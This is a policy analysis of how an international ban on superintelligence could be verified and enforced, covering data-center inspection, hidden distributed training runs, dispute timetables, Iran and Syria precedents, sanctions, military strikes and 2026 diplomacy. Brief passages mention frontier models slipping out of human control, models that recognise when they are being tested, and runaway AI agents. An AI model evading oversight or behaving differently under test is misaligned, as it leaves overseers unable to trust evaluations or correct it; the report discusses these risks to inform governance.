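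The chemical weapons treaty handles this through "managed access." The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation. That works well enough in a factory where the evidence is a chemical, but in a data center the evidence is the computers themselves, and an inspector who saw only covered machines would learn little beyond their number.

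The coalition draft would let inspectors read training code and data under supervision, either at the site or through a secure system. A log would record what they opened, and they couldn't remove any data or storage devices. Re-running work inside the data center also helps keep the data confidential, because the result can be a simple match or mismatch.

These measures protect files better than they protect ideas. The list of approved techniques would somewhat reduce what companies lose through disclosure, since a secret method would have little value until developers had disclosed it to the technical staff for approval. Companies would still lose an advantage they now have, and would want to know who else could see their submissions.

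Under the coalition draft, the technical body must protect confidential information, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or South Korean company's training records could therefore reach the governments of the countries where its strongest competitors are based. The two powers need to check each other, but they don't need raw commercial data from everyone else. The technical body could send them its conclusions and release the data only if they disputed a conclusion.

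Military data centers are harder to check. Many contain more computing power than 16 H100s, and armies don't want foreign inspectors near the computers they use to plan operations. The coalition draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement may suffer if countries see such differences as unfair.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 offers a partial solution. Under it, American and Soviet inspectors were stationed outside certain missile factories for 13 years. They couldn't go in, but they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors outside a military data center could similarly measure its power, heat and network traffic. They would learn roughly how large it was and how heavily it was being used, but not whether it was training a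 model or simulating a warhead. Governments would have to add on-site checks at the largest military sites or accept a gap in a ban on superintelligence where a secret project would be most likely.

### Hidden and distributed training

The largest data centers would be hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s needs an enormous power supply and a large building, and Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find sites a tenth of that size. For smaller sites, their plan relies on domestic police working with international inspectors. This should catch a company that is hiding chips from its government, but not a government that is hiding them itself, unless a whistleblower, satellite images or a gap in the chip records reveals it.

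A developer could also spread the work over many small clusters. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 14 groups of eight H100s across three continents. By a standard estimate, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. This is well above the reporting threshold in the MIRI drafts, but each group was half the size of the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored.

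Fifty clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $25 million and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days at full speed, or in a month if slow connections left the chips idle half the time. The drafts make this illegal by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. Governments are also supposed to watch chip sales for signs that someone is assembling a large cluster.

Those rules give prosecutors a clear case once they know about the project, but they do little to help inspectors find it. Each site would look like an ordinary small business, and its network traffic could be encrypted. Inspectors would be more likely to trace the purchase of 800 chips or hear from one of the many people needed to run 50 sites. The chance of catching a distributed project therefore depends on keeping the number of unregistered chips small, and it falls as developers find ways to train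 a dangerous model with fewer chips.

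## From a suspected breach to a penalty

A government that finds signs of a hidden AI project has to persuade others to act before the project finishes. Both MIRI drafts set deadlines for the first few days of a dispute, but not for the verdict or the penalty.

### The agency draft's timetable

Suppose a government learns at noon on a Monday that a rival may be training a prohibited model at an undeclared site with 10,000 H100s. Under Article XI of the agency draft published by If Anyone Builds It, the government notifies the rival and informs the director-general and the executive council. The rival must acknowledge the notice by midnight on Tuesday. It must explain itself by noon on Saturday, if that deadline runs from the notice.

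If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the council for a challenge inspection. Assuming the council takes a day to approve it and the rival uses the full 24 hours it has to open the site, inspectors enter at noon on the second Monday.

| Step | Deadline | Who acts | Role of the technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a concern | None | Accusing government | Director-general receives a copy |
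| Acknowledgement | 36 hours | Accused government | None |
| Clarification | 5 days | Accused government | None |
| Vote on an inspection | None | Council, by majority | Can supply analysis |
| Access to the site | 24 hours after the council's call | Accused government | Inspect and report relevant facts |
| Finding of a violation | None | Council, by majority | Compile evidence and recommend measures, if the council asks |
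| Penalty | None | Council, by majority | None |

If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, order the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions," which can include military force. The council has no police or army, so other governments would have to enforce any order the country refused to follow.

At a realistic 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s need about three days to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size that began when the accuser sent its notice would be over by Thursday, two days before the rival had to explain itself. By the time inspectors arrived, the site could have performed 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The timetable works better for the largest runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips would take about 29 days, so inspectors could arrive with three-quarters of the work still to do.

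Scher and colleagues chose these deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own. They allow five days for a reply, half the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and suggest that even five may be too long.

An accuser can save time by requesting an inspection immediately. If the council approved it within a day, inspectors would enter within two days, by which time the site in the example would have completed about two-thirds of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. But neither draft clearly lets anyone order an undeclared site to stop work while the council considers the accusation. The treaty should let the director-general order such a site to switch off its chips for a few days. If the order was a mistake, the owner would lose some money but could then switch the chips back on.

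The technical staff also need a clearer right to publish their conclusions. They can analyze evidence and inspect the site, but the drafts don't require them to publish a conclusion before the council votes. If the drafts did, governments could still reject the conclusion but would have to do so openly.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

The two drafts differ on whether a powerful country can block a finding against itself. In the agency draft, eight of the 15 council members could find the United States or China in breach. In the coalition draft, the council decides by unanimous consensus, as MIRI explains, so either country could block such a finding.

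Governments had the same argument about nuclear weapons in 1946. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants. If a country seized a plant on its territory, other countries would have some warning before it could build a bomb. That June, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the United Nations with a revised plan that added swift punishment for violators. He insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

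The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto. It proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, while Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union never gave the consent the plan needed, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

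The veto was only one reason for the failure. Soviet leaders were already building a bomb, didn't want foreign inspectors in their country, and expected the United States to control a majority of votes in the new authority. Acheson thought the punishment clause added little, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the treaty said.

Acheson's point also applies to AI. Removing the veto would let the council condemn the United States or China, but it wouldn't give the council the power to make either country surrender its chips. The veto in the coalition draft also gives a country limited protection, because member states can take protective action without the council's approval. The United States could veto a finding against itself, but it couldn't use the veto to stop a Chinese cyberattack on the suspected data center.

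### Iran

The IAEA's dispute with Iran shows how much can happen between an expert finding and an agreed penalty. In May 2025, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. The sites had been part of a secret program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran never credibly explained the uranium particles inspectors had found, and the agency couldn't establish where the nuclear material was.

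On 12 June, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Its resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), stated that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The board put off deciding when to report the case to the UN Security Council. Nineteen of its 35 members voted for the resolution, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported that Iran immediately announced a new enrichment plant.

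Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 21 June. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could otherwise produce a nuclear weapon "in a very short time," according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. But when asked whether Iran was manufacturing a weapon, Grossi replied, "no, we have not said that," as LaPresse (2025) reported. Iran's foreign ministry accused Israel of using the board's resolution as a pretext, according to The Jerusalem Post. Israel had planned the operation well before the vote, so the resolution probably didn't cause it. But the case shows that inspectors can't control how governments use a finding, even when they state its limits carefully.

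UN sanctions on Iran returned by a separate route that avoided the veto. The Security Council had lifted them after a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. Any remaining participant could report a significant breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council adopted a resolution to continue the relief (UN News, 2025). A veto could only block that resolution, which would let the sanctions return.

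Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" in August 2025. Russia argued that they had no legal basis for it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay won only four of the council's 15 votes. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return the following evening. They did, but Russia and China refused to recognize them, which weakened their effect.

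The sanctions and the bombing didn't get inspectors back in. After the board passed another critical resolution in November 2025, Iran canceled an agreement on resuming inspections, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. An interim agreement in June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, according to Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Grossi expected inspections to follow, but Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that Iran would allow them only after a final deal.

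The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding it in breach. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Associated Press's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) described new penalties as unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

By mid-November, inspectors still couldn't enter the bombed sites. They couldn't verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which they should check every month and which Grossi said could be enough for up to ten bombs. They also didn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran said talks on inspections couldn't go ahead under the threat of attack. Western governments replied that nothing technical prevented access and accused Iran of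 "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

The inspectors established that Iran had hidden material, which gave a majority of the board a shared basis for condemning it. The strikes wrecked the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also left the world knowing less about Iran's uranium. Similarly, an attack on an AI data center would destroy the chips, but it might leave inspectors unable to learn whether someone had already copied the model to another country.

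### Syria

In Syria, it was hard to get an official body to name the culprit. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but chemical attacks continued during its civil war. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several of them, including a sarin attack that killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that November. The OPCW's own investigators could still confirm a chemical attack, but their mandate didn't let them say who was responsible.

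In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. No state has a veto in the OPCW's conference, so Russia couldn't block the decision. The new investigation team reported in April 2020 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. It later reached similar conclusions about a 2018 attack on Saraqib and, in 2023, about one that killed 43 people in Douma.

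After the first report, the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites involved. Syria didn't comply. In April 2021, the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. It was the first time the OPCW had done this to a member.

The experts had created a detailed public record that Syria's allies could reject but not suppress. But the penalty came four years after the attacks described in the team's first report, and losing its vote in The Hague did little harm to a government fighting for survival. The Security Council could have done more, though in 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria. Inspectors got real cooperation from the Syrian government only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

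The 2018 decision is a useful precedent for an AI treaty. The treaty should from the start give its technical staff the power to name a violator. Otherwise, member states would have to negotiate that power during a crisis, when the accused government's allies have the most reason to refuse it.

### Penalties short of force

The mildest penalties work best when a company has broken the rules without its government's support, because the country's police can arrest those responsible and seize the chips. Both MIRI drafts require governments to set penalties strong enough to deter forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could even consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. These measures don't help if the government is running the project.

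Other countries can then use trade to penalize the offender. Under a certification system, they could refuse products made with the offender's AI. They could also stop selling it chips. Under both drafts, officials would normally refuse sales of AI chips to countries outside the treaty and allow sales between members. For chip-making equipment, officials would consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty.

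| Measure | Who acts | How soon it could stop a training run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic prosecution | The offender's own government | Hours, if police seize the chips | Fails if the government is responsible |
| Loss of market access | Importing countries | Months or years | Weak against large economies |
| Refusal to sell chips | Countries in the supply chain | Months or years | Leaves existing chips running |
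| Financial sanctions | Individual states or the Security Council | Months or years | The offender may accept the cost |
| Remote shutdown of chips | States that hold the keys | Minutes or hours | Needs secure technology in advance |

Trade measures are slow because a country that already has enough chips can finish a training run without buying any more. They are also least useful against the United States and China, the two most likely offenders, because the United States is home to the leading chip designers and China is building its own supply chain.

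Broader sanctions can push a government to negotiate, as they helped do with Iran before 2015. But they didn't stop North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions work by making a program expensive over several years, so they are little help against a project whose leaders expect to finish it in months and gain a decisive advantage.

Scher and colleagues mention faster options that their draft doesn't adopt. American and Chinese officials could install switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. Chips could also require regular approval from several governments to keep working, or countries could keep important data centers in a third country that could seize them. These measures would make a treaty enforceable even against a great power. But a rival or a hacker who gained control of the switches could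 disable computers that hospitals and banks rely on. Requiring regular approval seems safer than installing switches that permanently disable chips, because governments could reverse a mistake.

A country might try to avoid penalties by leaving the treaty. Both drafts require 12 months' notice, during which the country must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A country that wanted to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply, so the drafts state that countries are still subject to protective action after they leave.

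The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member and can authorize force, but any of its five permanent members could veto measures against itself or a friendly country. An AI treaty could reduce this problem for its own penalties by borrowing the snapback idea. For instance, chip sales to a country could stop automatically when the technical staff reported a serious breach, and resume only if two-thirds of the council voted for it. Governments would have to agree to the rule before any accusation, when each might still expect it to apply mainly to others.

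### Military action against a superintelligence project

Article XII is the most disputed part of both drafts. It lets a member state take protective action when there is "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging the project with a cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centers, and they can target a country that never joined the treaty.

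The article allows force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The council reviews each attack only afterward. The attacker must stop if the treaty organization certifies that the dangerous work has ended, so the technical staff have a formal role in ending an attack but not in approving it.

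Scher and colleagues justify the clause as self-defense. They believe superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so a foreign project would threaten each country as seriously as an armed attack. They also think it might be too late to respond once such a system existed. They argue that leaders who understood this danger would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it. Stating the threat of force openly would deter more projects and let governments agree on limits in advance.

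The UN Charter is a serious obstacle to enforcing a ban by force. It forbids countries to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorizes it or they act in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Many lawyers accept that a country may strike first when an attack is imminent, but training an AI model isn't an armed attack, and the developer may not intend to harm anyone. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

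A new treaty can't simply override this rule, because the Charter takes priority over other agreements. Supporters could reply that countries would consent to the risk of attack when they joined. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent, since it allows the union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But an assembly of all the members makes that decision, while the MIRI drafts let one government decide alone. Consent also can't justify attacking a country that hasn't joined the treaty.

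The requirement to try other measures first may give little protection, because it doesn't apply to "emergencies and time-sensitive situations." A prohibited training run can finish in days, so an attacker could claim that almost any case was urgent.

The drafts presume that any unauthorized training run above the limit is an attempt to create superintelligence, which adds to the danger. A company that slightly exceeded the limit, using about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's compute, could give a rival country an argument for bombing it. The presumption is a sensible way to decide whether someone broke a training limit, but it shouldn't count as evidence that a model threatens humanity.

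Governments have attacked on mistaken evidence before. In 1998, the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because of a soil sample that it said contained an ingredient of nerve gas. Outside experts disputed the evidence, and the factory had produced much of the country's medicine. In 2003, the United States led an invasion of Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. UN inspectors had worked in Iraq until days before the invasion and had asked for more months to finish their inspections.

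A mistake about a nuclear power could be far worse. If China bombed a suspected data center in Nevada, the United States would be very unlikely to treat the attack as legitimate enforcement, even though both drafts forbid members from retaliating against a proper protective action. A cyberattack would be less provocative, but it could spread. Stuxnet, which reportedly came from the United States and Israel and damaged Iranian centrifuges, also infected computers in many other countries.

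Scher and colleagues are right that a treaty can't stop a frightened government from using force. But Article XII could make an attack politically easier by giving every member a legal argument for one. A safer clause would require a published finding from the technical staff and a council vote that excludes the accused. A government might still ignore this procedure in an emergency, but it would then have to justify its attack without the treaty's support.

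### How certain should the experts be?

The right standard of proof depends on the consequences of the finding. Suppose that wrongly switching off a data center for a few days would cost $20 million, while failing to stop a real breach would do $2 billion of harm. Switching it off is then worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above about 1%. At that threshold, the organization would switch off many compliant data centers for each one in breach, which would be acceptable only if it compensated the owners and reopened the sites quickly.

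The calculation is much harder for an airstrike. Imagine that a strike would start a war that killed 100 million people, and that superintelligence would otherwise kill all 8 billion. If the suspected project was certain to produce superintelligence unless someone destroyed it, the strike would save lives on average as long as the chance that the project existed was above 1 in 80. But if only one in a thousand such projects would lead to that disaster, the strike would on average kill more people than it saved, even if the project was certain to exist. The case for force therefore depends both on whether the breach is real, which inspectors can gather good evidence about, and on how dangerous it is, which scientists deeply disagree about.

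Even a reliable alarm can be weak evidence of a breach when few sites are cheating. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 sites, two of which are cheating. If it catches 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, it would flag about 12 sites, of which ten would be innocent. Those flags would justify inspecting all 12 sites but not bombing any of them.

The MIRI drafts hardly distinguish between these decisions. An inspection requires "credible information," and protective action requires "credible evidence." Experts could instead report their findings at three levels:

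- They can't confirm that the country is complying. The IAEA's board relied partly on a conclusion of this kind about Iran. It should be enough for an inspection, extra monitoring or a temporary shutdown.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach took place, which is the standard the OPCW's team used in Syria. That could justify stopping chip sales. For broad sanctions or the permanent loss of hardware, governments should want stronger proof, since these can do lasting harm to people who had no part in the breach.
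- Several independent kinds of evidence show a breach, and the experts have found no plausible innocent explanation. Governments should demand at least this much before they consider force, along with a separate assessment of how dangerous the project is and whether anything milder could stop it.

The main objection to such a high standard for using force is that a secret project could finish while the experts were still checking. This risk is real, but a treaty can reduce it by making projects take longer. Scher and colleagues note that if governments destroyed existing chips and closed the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. They decided against this because it would also end the use of today's AI. A smaller stock of chips, or chips that stop working without regular approval, would still give inspectors more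 time to investigate a suspicion.

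## What the major powers would accept

The United States and China could each defeat an AI treaty by staying out of it. Together they have about 90% of the leading AI computing power. Both governments treated AI as a security matter in 2026, but by early December neither had offered to let an international body stop a training run on its territory.

### The United Nations debates of September 2026

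AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral system for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He argued that Cold War rivals had accepted the need to manage a shared danger, as 정 reported in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (2026).

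President Donald Trump spoke less than an hour later and rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he also likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. Trump said the United States would watch AI through its own Justice Department, in remarks quoted in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

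The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which presided, argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise and is therefore a matter for the council. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

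尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, summarized the other positions. France's foreign minister wanted countries to write common rules under the UN. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any international talks to proceed by consensus. China's ambassador called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The Irish Times noted that China is open to oversight within the UN, but its ambassador's general appeal committed it to very little.

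### American controls at home

The American government is willing to control AI but objects to letting others do it. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes how the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release. The administration then used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which forced the company to disable both that model and the more powerful Mythos.

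A week after the General Assembly speech, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work without a common standard.

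The accord could still prepare the way for a treaty. If the audits prove rigorous, an American regulator could use them as evidence when applying for the kind of certificate that Trager and colleagues propose. But the companies choose their own auditors, and a future administration could drop the accord.

The accord's name could also confuse American officials, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. They might read a ban on superintelligence as a ban on chatbots. Negotiators would have to define the term in the treaty, as the coalition draft does.

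### China's plans

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards covering every stage of an AI system's life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These would be national rules, enforced by Chinese officials.

That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on governing AI globally. It warned that leading models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment knew of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials to discuss a ban, but it doesn't commit the government to one.

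China also has its own plan for an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The original proposal emphasized coordinating national rules and giving developing countries better access to AI, and it was not for an inspectorate. It is unclear how far the plan has advanced.

China's openness to UN oversight is hard to judge because American opposition means China hasn't had to prove it. A common limit on training would also restrict Chinese companies less than their American rivals, which have more computing power. A better test would be whether China let foreign inspectors count the chips in one of its large data centers. It already admits chemical weapons inspectors to its factories, so it could conceivably agree to this too.

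### What governments have agreed to

The most important agreement of 2026 was also one of the narrowest. At a summit in Washington in late September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The main difference between the two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is that only the American one refers to "super intelligence." Hürriyet Daily News reports in *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* that officials had earlier discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats.

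The channel could stop China or the US from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country can build. It also depends on their wider relations, which are fragile. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the same summit extended their trade truce by only two months.

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to submit to mandatory testing before release. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed." The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South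 Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

Under that plan, the institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model but might not be able to stop anyone from training it. A scientific committee would still gain some influence if it decided when a model had crossed a threshold, because governments would then have to discuss the model. Any government that wanted to avoid that discussion would have a reason to dispute the committee's tests.

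On 9 November, six countries went further in one respect by including companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and seven other companies. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and a public collection of testing tools and non-sensitive results. The companies must meet standards that national authorities set or recognize, so an international committee could improve the tests but not enforce them.

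| Possible power of an international body | United States | China | Leaders behind the September appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Agreed to a channel with China | Agreed to a channel with the United States | In favor |
| Setting common standards | Prefers national rules | Plans national standards, open to UN oversight | In favor |
| Verifying compliance | Opposed to global controls | No specific commitment | Want UN members to explore it |
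| Banning a system | Opposed to global controls | No specific commitment | Not part of the appeal |

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* went much further, asking for an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached one by 5 December, and none of the year's declarations included enforcement close to what the call asked for.

The campaign can point to a few earlier successes. The United States and China have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance. Neither commitment required a government to admit inspectors or give up a more capable model. Other red lines that require little of governments, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, are therefore the most likely to come next.

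### A ban, a slower pace or more resilience

Supporters of a binding ban think these agreements don't address the main danger. Miotti argues that nobody knows how to control AI vastly smarter than people, and that a treaty is the only solution because even if one company found a way, another could still build an uncontrollable system. Miotti thinks a treaty would be enforceable for now because few companies make the necessary chips and satellites can find the largest data centers. Researchers have mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available images.

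Miotti and MIRI expect this advantage to shrink as algorithms and chips improve. Miotti acknowledges that the US government has little interest in cooperation, but points to support for a ban from people as far apart politically as Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits. Such support helps, although these former officials and legislators cannot sign a treaty themselves.

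Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow the most advanced AI work without a general pause. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let governments block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

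Suppose a company now produces a much stronger model every six months. If it couldn't do other useful work during the wait, the interval would grow to eight or nine months, and the company would produce about three models in two years instead of four. Testers would have more time to examine each model, but the models would keep getting stronger. Amodei's plan would therefore help most if testers could reach reliable conclusions in 90 days, which they can't yet do for a model that recognizes tests.

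Amodei's international proposals are also easier for governments to accept than a ban. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the Security Council for narrow prohibitions that every country could support, systems for verifying commitments, and common tests with a way to notify other countries of serious incidents.

According to Axios, Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," the term for companies shaping regulation to serve themselves. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor can't, and a rule that slowed everyone might preserve its lead. The suspicion is reasonable, but the plan could also hurt Anthropic badly, because it lets the government block the company's own training. Who benefits would depend on the details. Smaller companies would have little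 to fear if the rules covered only the most powerful models and neither Anthropic nor its competitors chose the evaluators.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, raised a related objection at the Security Council. He said the biggest danger is an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI and mandatory sharing of complete records of what AI agents do. Open models would spread power more evenly but would also make a later ban harder to enforce.

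Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the advocates of a ban about what drives the danger. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, they accept that AI will transform society but expect people and organizations to determine how quickly. They favor reforming institutions and strengthening society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defense. For example, a hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is safer whichever AI model the attacker used.

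If resilience can protect societies from advanced AI, an international committee should concentrate on incidents and defenses, and governments could accept its advice without giving up much authority. If a superintelligence could defeat any defense, resilience would at best delay the harm. Governments can improve their defenses before settling this question, but they need to settle it before they accept inspectors whose main job is to prevent superintelligence.

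In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to act without waiting for a treaty. Each would license AI companies, halt the development of AI that improves itself, and exclude from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. A large market such as the EU could do this alone, but it would have to rely on its own scientists, and a foreign company could leave that market and keep training its models.

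### The lack of a precedent

History gives governments little reason to expect their rivals to hold back. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Most well-known arms treaties left the major powers a substitute for what they gave up. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, it still had nuclear ones. The 1963 test ban let the nuclear powers continue testing underground. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered only missiles launched from land, so both sides could keep similar weapons on ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union had no substitute for the bomb it was still developing in 1946, and it never accepted the Baruch Plan.

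The best counterexample may be the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet defenses against ballistic missiles. Neither country had another way to shoot down missiles aimed at its cities. But the available defenses didn't work well, and each country could still deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, which served much the same purpose. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build better defenses.

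Miotti cites nuclear nonproliferation as evidence that rivals can cooperate, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence is probably part of the reason. More importantly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, so it is a precedent for major powers stopping others from getting them. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept it as such a precedent, and consider nonproliferation combined with rules on use the only multilateral option with a strong historical record. An AI version might let the United States and China keep the most advanced models and prevent everyone else from building them. That would not stop either country from creating superintelligence.

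The alternatives are also difficult. Emery-Xu and colleagues think restrictions backed by verification would address more risks but may face problems that technology can't solve. They also reconsider an international monopoly, in which a single joint project would do the most dangerous work. Monitoring could be less intrusive, because inspectors would not have to distinguish permitted advanced projects from forbidden ones. But countries would give up more sovereignty, and the project's scientists would have great power. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which option is most feasible.

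### The argument from shared danger

The usual reply is that superintelligence, unlike earlier weapons, would also threaten the country that built it. A bomb gives its owner an advantage, but according to Miotti, no country has an interest in anyone developing a technology that could overpower every government. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar appeal to the Security Council, saying that competing countries have sometimes come together over a powerful new technology (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

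A simple model shows how far this argument holds. Suppose a country gains 10 points if it alone controls superintelligence, loses 10 if its rival does, and loses 100 if nobody can control it. Let *p* be the chance of losing control if one country builds it, and *q* the chance if both race. In a race, each country is equally likely to win, so the 10-point gain and loss cancel out on average.

| Average result for the country | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
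|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −10 − 90*p* |
| Country builds | 10 − 110*p* | −100*q* |

If its rival holds back, a country gains from building only when *p* is below 1 in 11 (about 9%). Above that level, it has no reason to cheat on a rival that complies. A shared danger that large therefore removes the main obstacle that Emery-Xu and colleagues identify.

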